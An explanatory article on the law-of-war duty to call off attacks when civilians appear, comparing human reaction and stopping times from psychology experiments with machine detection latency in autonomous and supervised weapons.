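# Human reaction time and machine processing speed in calling off attacks when civilians appear

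## The duty to call off an attack and the time it allows

The laws of war (also called international humanitarian law or the law of armed conflict) require an attacker to call off an attack if it becomes clear that it would harm civilians unlawfully. This duty continues after the weapon is released. Suppose a pilot has dropped a guided bomb on an army truck parked beside a road, and a civilian walks into view on the pilot's screen while the bomb is still falling. Someone must notice the figure, recognise a civilian, judge whether the strike has become unlawful and, if so, redirect the bomb away from the road. Whether there is enough time depends on how quickly the people and electronics respond and how sharply the bomb can turn.

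Computers process sensor data faster than people do. Some writers argue that weapons should therefore be allowed to call off their own attacks, while others argue that this speed will leave people unable to stop them. The debate over "meaningful human control", the demand that people keep real, informed influence over each use of force, depends partly on which view is right.

### What the rule requires

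Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty adopted in June 1977, requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that they are aiming at something other than a military objective, or at something with special protection, such as a hospital. They must also do so if it becomes apparent that the attack would probably cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage they anticipate.

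Seeing a civilian on the screen does not automatically require the pilot to call off the attack. The truck remains a military objective, and the pilot has to weigh the likely harm against the value of destroying it. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), two lawyers at the US Naval War College, suggest in *Out of the Loop* that in intense fighting it would generally be reasonable to accept one civilian death for one enemy tank. Many people will find that exchange repellent, and Schmitt and Thurnher say the answer depends on the state of the war, since a tank far from the front is worth less than one firing on friendly troops. The pilot therefore needs time to make this judgement after spotting a civilian.

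"Cancel" and "suspend" also differ in practice. A gun crew can suspend an attack by ceasing fire, then resume when the street is empty. Once a bomb is falling, its crew cannot pause the attack and can only cancel it.

The Protocol binds only the states that have joined it. There were 169 in April 2010, according to *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010) by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war. The United States, Israel and India have not joined, but they are still subject to customary law, the rules that bind states because states generally follow them and accept them as law. The ICRC's 2005 study of customary law restates the duty as Rule 19, which requires each party to a conflict to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack in the same two cases. According to the ICRC's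 online casebook, the rules on the conduct of hostilities apply as custom in civil wars as well as in wars between states. Schmitt and Thurnher, writing as lawyers in the service of a state that never joined the Protocol, call the 2005 study a non-binding compilation but agree that Article 57 reflects customary law.

### "Apparent" and "feasible"

Article 57(2)(b) does not say who must call off an attack, or to whom the reason for doing so must be apparent. The preceding provision, on checks before launch, is addressed to those who plan or decide upon an attack. In a drone strike, a pilot, a camera operator, an analyst on another continent and a commander may each have only some of the information, and the analyst may spot a child whom the pilot misses. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared its understanding that the duty extends only to people with the authority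 and the practical possibility to cancel or suspend the attack. On that reading, the analyst's information has to reach someone who can stop the weapon, and the seconds spent passing it on reduce the time left to do so.

Schmitt and Thurnher, drawing on the British military manual, hold attackers to the information from all sources that is reasonably available to them at the time. They also insist that an attack be judged by what the attackers could reasonably expect. If an attacker reasonably expects five incidental deaths and the strike unforeseeably causes fifteen, the question is still whether five would have been excessive. The same reasoning applies to a late cancellation. If an investigator freezes the video a week later and finds a civilian in the corner of the frame, that does not show that the civilian was apparent to the crew watching it live.

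Not every doubt obliges the crew to stop. The Protocol requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, but according to Schmitt and Thurnher, the doubt must be strong enough to make a reasonable attacker hesitate. A smudge at the edge of a thermal image may not raise enough doubt. A second look may show that the smudge is a woman with a bag, but looking again uses some of the time left to call off the attack.

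Autonomous weapons make it even harder to say when something has become "apparent", because a weapon's software might class a shape as a child while no person is watching the feed. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the ICRC takes the view that only people can determine whether an attack is lawful and that they cannot delegate this to a machine process. Jensen (2020), a law professor at Brigham Young University, argues nearly the opposite in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*. He reads Article 57 as prescribing an analysis without requiring a human to carry it out, and he thinks weapons may one day do it as well as people or better. A classification inside the weapon could perhaps trigger the duty by itself if Jensen is right. If the ICRC is right, the question becomes what the person who activated the weapon should have foreseen.

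The word "feasible" appears in Rule 19 and in other parts of Article 57, but not in Article 57(2)(b). States and scholars read it in much the same way throughout. The usual interpretation, which Schmitt and Thurnher quote, is "practicable or practically possible", taking into account all the circumstances at the time, humanitarian and military. Algeria's declaration on the Protocol, reproduced in the World Intellectual Property Organization's treaty database, refers to the circumstances and to the information and means available at the time. For a weapon in flight, information and means cover whether anyone knew about the civilian and whether the bomb could still be diverted.

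Whether an attacker can feasibly call off an attack depends on military considerations as well as physics. Schmitt and Thurnher include among these the survival of the weapon system and its operators. A crew that could steer its bomb away only by circling for longer within range of enemy missiles might argue that this was not feasible, and a court would have to decide what a reasonable attacker would have risked. Feasibility is even harder to judge when no crew is involved. Sassòli (2014), an international lawyer who is broadly hopeful about autonomous weapons, concludes in *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* that lawyers will have to redefine the feasibility of precautions for attacks by such systems.

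### Checks before launch

The duty to cancel or suspend an attack is easy to confuse with two earlier duties. Article 36 of the Protocol requires states to review, before using a new weapon, whether international law would forbid its use. The review covers the weapon's normal, intended use. Schmitt and Thurnher point out that it cannot settle whether attackers took feasible precautions in a given strike, because precautions depend on the circumstances. Before each attack, Article 57(2)(a) requires planners to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to refrain from launching the attack if they expect excessive civilian harm.

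A planner can do all of that properly and still have a duty to cancel the attack, because that duty concerns what changes or comes to light afterwards. The truck, for example, was alone when the pilot released the bomb. Schmitt and Thurnher give the example of an air-launched cruise missile with a range of up to 2,000 miles, whose long flight leaves plenty of time for conditions at the target to change.

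If a weapon selects its own targets, commanders have to make more of their judgements about an attack when they activate it. They do not know exactly what the weapon will strike, or when, so the ICRC wants them to assess in advance every strike it might carry out, over the whole area and period in which it is active, and to allow for reasonably foreseeable changes between activation and strike. Schmitt and Thurnher view such weapons much more favourably but reach a similar conclusion. They write that the longer it has been since a person last set the weapon's parameters, the greater the risk of results the commander did not anticipate, and the less reasonable the decision to use it generally becomes. Their example is a study of daily movements in the target area, which goes out of date as people change their habits. Launch may be the last chance for anyone to exercise judgement if the weapon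 operates underwater or the enemy jams radio links.

Foresight of this kind reduces how often civilians surprise an attacker late in an attack, but it does not protect civilians who appear anyway. Whether an attacker may lawfully use a weapon that nobody can recall is a separate dispute, which depends on how much foresight can make up for the inability to call off the attack.

### Autonomous weapons, supervised weapons and decision support

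An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. The US Department of Defense defined it in nearly those words in a 2012 directive, and the ICRC's definition is close to that. The ICRC adds that the weapon's sensors register heat, shape, speed or radar emissions, and that it strikes when the readings match a general "target profile". Israel's Harpy NG is an example. According to a description Jensen quotes, it attacks enemy radars and can stay in the air for up to nine hours above an area a person has chosen.

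A person watches a supervised autonomous weapon in real time and can stop it. The standard example is the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that defends warships against incoming missiles. The ICRC notes that human-supervised guns of this type let the user cancel or suspend an attack. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, classes the Phalanx as "automatic" rather than autonomous because it follows a set sequence in a structured setting.

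Human Rights Watch sorts weapons by whether a person is "in the loop" (must give the command), "on the loop" (can override) or "out of the loop". It also counts on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous if their supervision is so limited that the supervisor makes no real difference. This distinction matters more for timing than the labels do, because a person who can override a weapon may not have time to do so.

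A decision-support system is software that recommends targets or actions to a person who makes the formal decision. A well-known example is the Israeli military's Habsora ("the Gospel"), which proposes attack sites for human analysts to review. The ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons excludes such tools.

The guided bomb in the opening example belongs to none of these groups, because the pilot chose the truck. Neither does a "fire and forget" missile, which locks onto a target that a pilot has identified and then flies to it without human involvement. Schmitt and Thurnher call it semi-autonomous and say its use is commonplace. Some conventional weapons therefore cannot be stopped after launch.

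### Two arguments from speed

One argument is that a weapon able to monitor its target and halt its own attack could do so sooner than a person could, which would give civilians who appear late a better chance of survival. Before a person can act, light must reach the eye, the brain must interpret it, and a command must travel down the nerves to the muscles. Electronics can do the equivalent work much faster.

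Opponents agree that machines react faster than people, but they fear the result. If machines also find targets and fire at machine speed, an attack will be over before the human supervisor understands what is happening. The supervisor will have a formal veto but no time to use it.

Thomas Adams, a retired US Army colonel, warned in the army journal *Parameters* in 2001 that coming weapons would be too fast, too small and too numerous for people to direct. The political scientist P. W. Singer quoted him in *Wired for War* (2009) and applied the warning to a weapon already in use, the C-RAM, a land-based version of the Phalanx that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds. Singer wrote that its operator has about half a second to override it, and that few are willing to challenge the machine's judgement, which they believe is better than their own. Human Rights Watch drew on that passage in 2012.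 In his report of April 2013, Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, made the more general point that the power to override a robot may be limited in practice when its decisions take nanoseconds.

In its 1987 commentary on the Protocol, the ICRC warned that technology would destroy man if he let it master him. The passage, as Human Rights Watch quotes it, concerns remote weapons and battlefield sensors that reduce the soldier's role, and does not mention speed.

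The first argument is harder to attribute to anyone in particular. Human Rights Watch reports that the roboticist Ronald Arkin expected autonomous weapons to sense more information than people and process it faster. Sassòli repeats the claim, citing Singer, and adds that a robot can delay force until the last, most appropriate moment because it has no life of its own to protect. These claims could support the argument, but they concern a weapon that has not yet fired. Arkin's "ethical governor", a software check on legality, withholds permission to shoot, and Sassòli's robot delays shooting. Neither involves recalling a missile already on its way, which is a different engineering problem.

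Schmitt and Thurnher foresee "shut-down criteria", under which a weapon disengages or asks an operator for guidance when the likely civilian harm exceeds a limit that a person has set. They never argue that it would do so sooner than a person, so they are not a source for the claim about earlier stopping, though they sometimes look like one. Crediting Adams, Singer and the computer scientist Noel Sharkey, they argue instead that people may be unable to keep up with the tempo of battle and that a force without autonomous weapons would lose the initiative. Heyns, too, mentioned the superior reaction time of autonomous systems as one reason militaries are drawn to them.

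People's slow reactions are therefore a reason to build these weapons, to fear them, and to hope that they might spare civilians. All three reasons could hold at once, since a weapon might abort an attack faster than any pilot and also leave its supervisor with nothing to do. The camps disagree about whether the weapon can be relied on to call off its own attack. Speed alone doesn't make it reliable, because a quick finding that no civilians are present is worthless if it is wrong. Even Schmitt and Thurnher doubted, in 2013, that machines would soon be able to weigh military advantage on their own. They proposed that people set the limits beforehand. The machine can then act quickly, but only because a person has already done the slow part without seeing the scene.

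### Warning time and stopping time

Both arguments are easier to test by measuring two intervals that start when civilians become visible to the sensor or person watching. Warning time ends at impact, and stopping time ends when the weapon can no longer harm those civilians. Attackers can call off a strike only if stopping time is shorter than warning time.

Stopping time is a sum:

stopping time = recognition + decision + action + signal delay + diversion

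Recognition runs from the first usable image to the realisation that it shows a civilian. Decision is the legal and military judgement, including any call to a superior with the authority to abort. Action is the physical response, such as moving a hand to a control, and for a person it includes the delay in nerves and muscles. Signal delay is the time the command takes to reach the weapon, perhaps by satellite. Diversion is the time the weapon then takes to turn far enough away, or to disarm itself and fall where the debris will hurt nobody.

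The last two terms, diversion time and signal delay, set a deadline well before impact. This deadline is the last abort point, the latest moment at which a command can still work. Schmitt and Thurnher write that people can sometimes judge a strike's lawfulness up to the moment of impact. That is true, but a judgement made after the last abort point cannot change the outcome. A person supervising an autonomous weapon may have even less time, because their veto window opens only when the machine announces an attack and closes at the last abort point.

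A strike that nobody could have stopped in time is not automatically a crime. Stopping it was not feasible, so any fault must lie earlier, in the choice of weapon or the decision to launch. If there was time to stop the strike, that alone proves little, because the crew may have had good reason to think it was still lawful.

Sometimes an attack cannot be called off in time, whatever the equipment. A family asleep inside the target building may never come into view, which leaves no warning time for a person or a computer to react. There is also no warning if no person or sensor watches the target after launch. When there is some warning, a computer can shorten recognition, decision and action, and a computer aboard the weapon can also remove most of the signal delay. The time needed to divert the weapon still depends on its fins and remaining height.

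## How long a person takes to notice, decide and stop

For the pilot watching the truck, the first delay in stopping comes from his own eyes and brain. Psychologists have timed most stages of a human response in milliseconds (thousandths of a second), though nearly always with clearer pictures and simpler decisions than a strike involves. A person who is ready and waiting can respond in about a quarter of a second, but a surprised person takes several times as long. Nerves and muscles account for very little of the difference.

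### Recognising a person, and then a civilian

Thorpe, Fize and Marlot (1996), in *Speed of processing in the human visual system*, showed people photographs they had never seen before for 20 milliseconds each. The participants had to decide whether each one contained an animal, responding in one case and holding still in the other. Electrodes on the scalp picked up a difference in brain activity between the two cases about 150 milliseconds after the picture appeared, so the brain had done the visual work for this task by then.

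Responding by hand takes longer. *Opinion on the event-related potential signature of automatic detection of violated regularity* reviews later experiments of the same type, in which the earliest reliable hand responses came at about 260 milliseconds. That leaves about 110 milliseconds for deciding, preparing the movement and making it. The 260 milliseconds is a minimum, because it marks the first moment at which correct responses clearly outnumber wrong ones. Accounts of the 1996 experiment disagree about its quickest hand responses. The same review puts the earliest below 300 milliseconds, while *Differential Visual Processing of Animal Images, with and without Conscious Awareness* gives 390. Eye movements are faster. People asked to look towards whichever of two pictures contained an animal took 228 milliseconds on average, and their earliest reliable glances came at about 120.

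Training does not seem to shorten this first look. Fabre-Thorpe, Delorme and colleagues (2001), in *A limit to the speed of processing in ultra-rapid visual categorization*, found that after people practised on the same set of photographs for three weeks, they categorised new scenes just as fast as the familiar ones.

Finer distinctions take longer. Macé, Joubert and colleagues (2009), in *The Time-Course of Visual Categorizations*, found that people needed another 40 to 65 milliseconds to decide that an animal was a bird or a dog. Most of their errors involved other animals. When the pictures included no other animals, people recognised the bird or dog as quickly as they recognised "an animal". A drone crew looking for civilians faces something like the harder version of this task whenever fighters are also in view, because every figure on the screen is a person.

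The comparison is limited because a dog is easy to recognize, while a man carrying something long could be a farmer or a gunman. The crew may have to watch what he does next before they can tell. That can take seconds or minutes, and faster perception would not shorten it.

### Choosing a response

Once the pilot has recognised a civilian, he has to choose what to do. In 1952 the British psychologist W. E. Hick proposed that reaction time grows with the logarithm of the number of options. Psychologists often write Hick's law as

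RT = a + b log₂(n + 1)

where RT is the average reaction time and n is the number of equally likely signals, each with its own response. The constant a covers whatever does not depend on the number of options, and b is the time added each time n + 1 doubles.

Suppose that a is 200 milliseconds and b is 150, figures chosen to make the arithmetic easy. With one possible signal, the base-2 logarithm of 2 is 1 and the response takes 350 milliseconds. With three signals it takes 500, and with seven it takes 650. Going from three signals to seven adds 150 milliseconds, the same as going from one to three.

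Hick drew partly on data that the German philosopher Merkel had collected by 1885. According to the review *Information Theory and Cognition*, Merkel's subjects rested their ten fingers on ten keys and lifted the matching finger when a numeral appeared, with Arabic numerals 1 to 5 for the right hand and Roman numerals I to V for the left. Hick added the 1 to n because he counted "no signal" as one more possibility. His formula had no constant a. Later users added one and usually dropped the + 1. *Probabilistic Decision Making with Spikes* defends adding the constant, arguing that some of the delay, such as sensory processing and the movement itself, remains no matter how few options there are.

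*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* describes studies in which reaction time rose with the number of choices, as Hick's law predicts, only in unpractised people. Well-trained people responded equally fast however many choices they had. An air force could therefore remove much of the delay from choosing between responses by giving crews a single abort control and drilling them in its use. Crews would still have to decide whether to abort, and Hick's law can't predict how long that takes, because in these experiments each signal has one correct response that the participant already knows.

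Having to check even a simple condition before acting can more than double reaction time. The Force Science Institute, a private American organisation that studies and teaches about police use of force, tested 102 experienced officers in Arizona with training pistols and a board of coloured lights. The officers already had the gun aimed and a finger on the trigger. Police1's *Can cops really avoid ‘extra’ shots?* reports that they took an average of 0.25 seconds to start pulling the trigger when one expected green light came on, ranging from 0.17 to 0.5 seconds. When they had to check that all three bulbs in a cluster were lit before firing, the average rose to 0.56 seconds. The finger movement was the same in both tests, so the extra 0.31 seconds went on looking and deciding.

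### Nerves and muscles

The brain's command takes about 20 milliseconds to travel the metre or so to the finger, because motor nerves in the arm carry signals at roughly 50 to 60 metres a second. The muscle then needs time to produce force, because the electrical signal has to spread through its fibres and the contraction has to take up slack in the tendon before the finger moves. Physiologists commonly put this lag at 30 to 50 milliseconds, although estimates vary with the muscle and the method, and some approach 100.

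Neuromuscular delay is typically 50 to 70 milliseconds. This fits the photograph experiments, where everything after the first 150 milliseconds, including the decision, took about 110 milliseconds. When an officer pulls the trigger a quarter of a second after a light comes on, neuromuscular delay accounts for about a quarter of the total, and seeing and deciding account for the rest. When an officer has to check three bulbs, the delay's share drops to about a ninth.

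Slow human nerves, which some writers contrast with fast electronics, cause the smaller part of the delay. If engineers could wire the pilot's brain directly to the abort control, they would save less than a tenth of a second. To save much more than that, a machine has to recognise the civilian or make the decision sooner, and those are also the stages at which it can be wrong.

### Surprise and long watching

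All the participants in the studies so far knew what the signal would look like and that it would come within seconds, and they had agreed to do nothing else while they waited. A pilot who has spent an hour confirming that a truck stands alone has no such warning. The nearest well-studied equivalent is a driver who has to brake.

Marc Green, an American psychologist, reviewed the research on braking times in *How Long Does It Take to Stop?* (2000). Published times varied widely, and he concluded that the most important factor was how much drivers expected the event. Drivers who know when and where the signal will come can detect it and move a foot from the accelerator to the brake in about 0.70 to 0.75 seconds. They need about 1.25 seconds for an unexpected but common signal, such as the brake lights of the car in front, and about 1.5 seconds when something suddenly moves into their path.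 Age, urgency and mental load shift these times somewhat.

Drivers have only one obvious response and have practised it for years, so the number of options cannot explain why surprise doubles their response time. The table shows Green's figures beside the police figures, with an assumed neuromuscular delay of 60 milliseconds throughout.

| Situation | Typical time | Share taken by nerves and muscles |
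|---|---|---|
| Pulling a trigger when one expected light comes on | 0.25 s | 24% |
| Pulling a trigger only if three bulbs light together | 0.56 s | 11% |
| Braking for a fully expected signal | 0.70–0.75 s | about 8% |
| Braking for the brake lights of the car in front | 1.25 s | 5% |
| Braking for an object that suddenly enters the road | 1.5 s | 4% |

The braking times include moving the foot from one pedal to the other, so recognition and decision don't account for all of the remaining time. But the foot moves just as far when the driver expects the signal, so the extra three-quarters of a second in the last row is mostly mental processing.

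A pilot could react faster than a surprised driver, because he may have a finger near the control and have recently been briefed to look out for civilians. He could also be much slower, because he may have to judge whether the law gives him reason to call off the attack, which a driver doesn't have to do before braking for a child in the road.

People who watch for a long time can also miss signals entirely. In 1948 the British psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments prompted by wartime radar operators who missed faint echoes late in their watches. His volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer step around a blank clock face and had to report the rare occasions when it took a double step. They missed roughly one in six of these during the first half hour and about one in four after that. Average reaction times leave out such misses because there is no response to time. For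 a civilian beside the truck, a miss is worse than any slow reaction in the table, because the operator never recognizes the civilian and so sends no command.

Drone crews may watch one compound for many hours, so Mackworth's result is a reason for concern about relying on a person at the screen as the safeguard. But his task was extremely dull, and a crew in the last half minute of a strike is probably alert. The larger danger then is that they are focused on the truck rather than the road beside it.

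### Starting an action and stopping one

The times above all measure how long people take to start an action. A pilot whose thumb is already moving towards the release button when a civilian appears must instead stop a movement his brain has set going, so times for stopping apply until release. They also apply to guns that keep firing for as long as someone holds the trigger. After release, the pilot must choose and start a new action, such as steering the bomb towards an empty field, so the times for choosing and starting apply.

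The speed of stopping is hard to measure because a successful stop produces no response to time. Psychologists use the stop-signal task to deal with this problem. Participants press a left or right key as quickly as they can when an arrow appears. On a minority of trials, a second signal, such as a cross replacing the arrow, appears a moment later to indicate that they should not press. The time between the arrow and the second signal is called the stop-signal delay. People usually manage to stop when the delay is short but press anyway when it is long.

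In 1984, Gordon Logan and William Cowan proposed the standard theory, which describes a race between two processes. The arrow starts a "go" process that ends in a key press, and the cross starts a "stop" process, which begins later. Whichever finishes first determines what the person does. *A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions* (Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues, 2019), which Logan co-wrote, explains how to use this model to estimate stop-signal reaction time, the time a person needs to hold back an action already under way.

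Take a participant who presses the key on 40% of stop trials despite the cross. According to the race model, the go process won on those trials because it was quick, so they should correspond to the fastest 40% of the participant's ordinary responses. If there were 200 ordinary trials, the 80th fastest marks the boundary. Suppose that this response took 480 milliseconds. The stop process must then typically finish 480 milliseconds after the arrow appears. The cross came on average 250 milliseconds after the arrow, so

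stop-signal reaction time = 480 − 250 = 230 milliseconds.

If a participant would have pressed at 400 milliseconds, a cross shown at 250 comes too late, because the stop process does not finish until 480. The same cross would stop a press due at 550. *Towards Conceptual Clarification of Proactive Inhibitory Control* works through a similar case in which half the stops fail, the median response time is 300 milliseconds and the average delay before the stop signal is 100, giving a stop-signal reaction time of 200. A pilot whose stop-signal reaction time is 230 milliseconds would need to see the civilian at least 230 milliseconds before his thumb was due to move, or he would press the button while already trying to stop.

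The estimate depends on the responding and stopping processes running independently, which researchers can test. Responses made despite a stop signal should be faster on average than ordinary responses, because only the quick ones finish before the stopping process does. If they are slower, Verbruggen and colleagues advise against calculating a stop-signal reaction time. They advise the same for anyone who fails on fewer than 25% or more than 75% of stop trials, and they recommend at least 50 stop trials per person even for comparing groups.

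Some of the advice for running the task in a laboratory makes its results optimistic for a battlefield. Verbruggen and colleagues recommend a stop signal that nobody could overlook, because stop-signal reaction time includes noticing the signal, but a civilian at the edge of a thermal image could be overlooked. Sometimes the stop process never starts, even when the stop signal appears at the same time as the arrow. The simpler calculations cannot detect these "trigger failures" and give a longer stop-signal reaction time instead, although more time would not have helped on those trials.

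Participants who expect a stop signal tend to delay their responses in case it comes, which spoils the measurement. Verbruggen and colleagues therefore recommend putting stop signals on only a quarter of trials and telling people not to wait. But waiting would help a pilot aiming at a parked truck. If nothing is lost by releasing the bomb two seconds later, he has two more seconds to see someone walk into view and call off the release.

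### Experiments with civilians and friends in the line of fire

Biggs, Cain and Mitroff (2015), in *Cognitive Training Can Reduce Civilian Casualties in a Simulated Shooting Environment*, tested whether people who are bad at stopping shoot more civilians. They recruited 88 young adults to play a Nintendo Wii game with a pistol-shaped remote control. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Firearm Shooting Errors Could Be Reduced Through Cognitive Training*, players cleared rooms that held three to nine armed enemies and one to five unarmed civilians. They lost points for each civilian they hit and failed the scenario if they hit five.

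Players who did worse on the stop-signal task or reported more symptoms of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) tended to shoot more civilians. Motor impulsivity, meaning restlessness such as finger tapping, did not predict civilian casualties.

Biggs and his colleagues then randomly assigned 57 of the players to practise either holding back responses or visual search on a computer, for an hour a day over three days. When everyone played the game again, the group that had practised holding back shot fewer civilians than before, while the visual search group had not changed. According to Duke Today's *Brain Training May Help Avoid Civilian Casualties* (2015), Biggs said the training had not simply taught people to shoot less, because they also hit more of the right targets.

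Because players were randomly assigned, it is reasonable to credit the training with the improvement in the game. The researchers did not know which part of the training worked or how long the benefit would last, and both the training and the test took place on a screen with nothing at stake. Players hit more enemies and fewer civilians, which suggests that they also became better at telling the two apart or at concentrating on the game, not only at stopping a finger movement.

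Wilson, Head and colleagues (2015), in *Friendly Fire and the Sustained Attention to Response Task*, suspected that people who keep meeting enemies get into a rhythm of firing and cannot break it when a friend appears. Eight students in New Zealand, with little or no experience of firearms, cleared one floor of a building with infrared guns. The researchers excluded one of them for not following instructions. Nine research assistants waited along the route, and only the foes wore hats. All nine pointed a gun at the student and fired after about a second, so a student who hesitated risked being shot.

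The students shot 3.6% of the friends they met when foes made up 11% of the encounters, 4.8% when foes made up 50%, and 23.5% when foes made up 89%. The last increase is large, but the 23.5% represents only six or seven mistakes, because each student met about four friends in the 89% condition, or 28 for the whole group. The students also differed a great deal from one another.

In the second experiment, thirteen students stood in a hallway and aimed at a doorway 5.8 metres away. Every four seconds, for 12 minutes, an assistant in a black balaclava stepped into view for about a second and a half, wearing a cap forwards to signal a friend or backwards to signal a foe. The students shot 32.7% of the friends when 89% of the appearances were foes, and 1.2% when 11% were. They also fired at foes sooner when foes were common, 1.11 seconds after the assistant was cued to step out, compared with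 1.25 seconds when foes were rare. Students who fired faster shot more friends (a correlation of −0.64 between response time and errors).

In a matching computer task with numbers, the same students wrongly responded to 55.4% of the rare "don't shoot" numbers. Wilson, Finkbeiner and colleagues later varied the share of "go" signals from 50% to 95% with 30 participants, and again people responded faster as those signals became more common (*Go-stimuli proportion influences response strategy in a sustained attention to response task*, 2016).

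Psychologists disagree about the cause. Wilson and his colleagues think that repeated firing leaves the movement so well prepared that people cannot hold it back in time. Others think that people's minds wander and they respond without taking in what they see. The 2015 paper calls that idea largely discredited, but several of its authors had been arguing against it for years. The link Biggs found with attention problems gives it some support but does not rule out the motor explanation, since a person without attention problems can still be primed to fire after seeing thirty enemies in a row. The answer would matter to an air force because slowing the pace of firing should help if the cause is a primed movement, while shorter watches should help if it is mind-wandering.

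Neither of the friendly-fire experiments measured stop-signal reaction time. Verbruggen and Logan (2015), in *Evidence for capacity sharing when stopping*, explain how the tasks differ. In a go/no-go task like Wilson's, a single signal tells people whether to respond, and the main result is how often they respond wrongly. In a stop-signal task, a later signal tells people to cancel a response they are already preparing. A friend stepping into a doorway presents a go/no-go decision. When a civilian walks in front of a target as the pilot presses the button, the pilot has to cancel a response, so Biggs's stop-signal results are the closer evidence.

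### Police officers who fire too many shots

Research on police shootings offers evidence on ceasing fire, which is how a gun crew ordinarily suspends an attack. Bill Lewinski of the Force Science Institute, who had written about the "stop shooting" response with Christa Redmann in 2009, tested it in the Arizona experiments. Officers pulled the trigger repeatedly while a green light was on and had to stop the instant it went out. On average, they fired one more round and began a second pull. Some stopped at once, while the slowest pulled the trigger six more times.

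A separate test by the forensic analyst Alexander Jason supports the same conclusion. Police1 reports that officers fired at least four intended shots before a stop light came on at a random moment. Of these officers, 69% fired at least one extra shot, including 17% who fired two and 8% who fired three.

Extra shots are thus common even when the officer wants to stop and the signal is unmistakable. Lewinski's larger claims need more caution. In their paper, Lewinski, William Hudson and Jennifer Dysterheft suggest that an officer who took 0.56 seconds to react to a stop signal could fire three or four extra rounds. That estimate uses the time officers took to *start* shooting after a more complicated signal, and it is well above the one to two rounds the same officers averaged in the stopping test. Lewinski told Police Magazine that an officer can fire four times in a second, and at that rate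 0.56 seconds allows about two shots. He also called the extra rounds "a law of physiology", which is hard to reconcile with the fact that some officers fired none.

Lewinski's institute has an interest in the answer because it teaches its findings in a five-day certification course. According to Police Magazine, his experiments kept a California officer who had shot a person in the back from facing criminal charges. Adams (2025), a researcher at the University of South Carolina, and his co-authors have since examined how reliable force science testimony is, writing for lawyers who encounter it in court.

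In the same set of experiments, 3% of the officers' shots were mistakes in the test with clusters of three bulbs. In a harder test, they had to watch the whole board and fire when every green light in a row was lit. They started shooting sooner, after 0.46 seconds on average instead of 0.56, because they learned to anticipate the pattern as it formed, but 8% of their shots were wrong. They failed to shoot when they should have in only 1% of trials in these two tests. People who think they know what is coming can respond faster than their usual reaction time, but they sometimes act on something that never happens. A crew watching a screen who have decided that a man is reaching for a weapon risk making the same mistake.

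### Drone and missile operators

The friendly-fire experiments used small samples of 7 or 13 students, but these can still reveal a large effect because each student took part in every condition and served as his or her own comparison. In the hallway experiment, the 95% confidence interval for the rise in friends shot, from few foes to many, runs from 21 to 42 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the rise. The 32.7% figure doesn't show that soldiers would shoot a third of the civilians they meet, because it depends on caps, a four-second rhythm and people who had hardly held a gun.

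*Can cognitive training improve shoot/don't-shoot performance?*, by Hamilton, Lambert and colleagues, including Biggs, also criticizes earlier studies of cognitive training for using untrained people, simulated weapons or both. Their own study used live fire, which restores the recoil and noise. The Wii may be closer to a drone crew's work in one respect, since a drone pilot also shoots at figures on a screen, with no recoil and no danger to himself, but the Wii players knew that nobody would die.

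Pace is a bigger obstacle to applying these results to drone crews. Wilson's students met someone every few seconds, and the habit of firing built up within minutes. A drone crew may release one missile in a shift, which leaves little chance for that habit to develop. If nearly all their strikes go ahead, the crew could still come to expect this, but that would be a habit of judgement, and these experiments did not test how such habits form. A helicopter gunner firing bursts at a group of men is much closer to the students in the building and the officers in Arizona.

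For a missile already in flight, Green's reaction times for surprised drivers are probably a better guide than any shooting experiment. Like those drivers, the operator has to notice something unexpected and start a new action. Drivers take about 1.5 seconds to do this when the right response is obvious, and an operator with a well-placed abort control might match them. This estimate is for one person acting alone on a clear image. Waiting for an analyst's warning would add time, as would any delay on the radio or satellite link.

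The officers in Arizona needed an extra 0.31 seconds just to check three light bulbs. The pilot who sees a woman beside the truck must weigh a death against a military advantage, which nobody in these experiments had to do.

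## How long a machine takes to detect a civilian

A computer watching the truck in place of the pilot, through a camera on the weapon, could go from the first usable image to an abort command in about a fifth of a second. A surprised driver takes about 1.5 seconds to brake. But the detectors that run this fast on small computers still miss many people, and they detect only that someone is there, not whether that person is a civilian.

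### From light to a detection

The camera first has to gather light, which takes a few milliseconds in daylight and longer in the dark. Anything that moves during a long exposure blurs. Ning and Vandewalle (2026), in *Event-Based Person Detection for Maritime UAV Search*, measured how this blur affects detection in drone video of people in the sea. They blended successive frames to imitate long exposures, then trained and tested two ordinary detectors on the blurred images. The better one scored 15.6% on the original video, 14.3% with an exposure of 50 milliseconds, 9.4% with 100 and 4.8% with 200. Long exposures also limit the frame rate, since a camera that exposes each frame for 100 milliseconds can record at most ten frames a second.

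These scores are average precision, the usual measure for detectors. It combines the share of real people that a detector finds with the share of its detections that are real, and a perfect detector scores 100%. The strict version, AP50:95, also rewards drawing a tight box around the person. The looser version, AP50, accepts any box that overlaps the true one by at least half, so the same detector scores much higher. A third measure, recall, is the share of people the detector finds at a given confidence setting. Recall is the easiest to relate to civilians, because the weapon would not stop for anyone the detector misses.

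The frame interval adds to the delay from exposure. A camera running at 30 frames a second takes a picture every 33 milliseconds, so someone who steps into view just after one frame does not appear until the next. The image then has to reach the computer. In *FlyPose*, Farooq, Brenner and Stütz (2026) flew a person detector on a drone and timed its processing. Padding and resizing each image took 0.5 milliseconds, finding the people in it took 13, and estimating one person's posture took another 6.5.

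Getting the video out of the camera took far longer, about 300 milliseconds. Farooq and his colleagues describe this as a one-time delay when the stream starts and say that a simpler camera connection would shorten it. A weapon whose camera was already running might avoid the delay. But if the video lagged by 300 milliseconds throughout the flight, the lag would exceed all the computing time.

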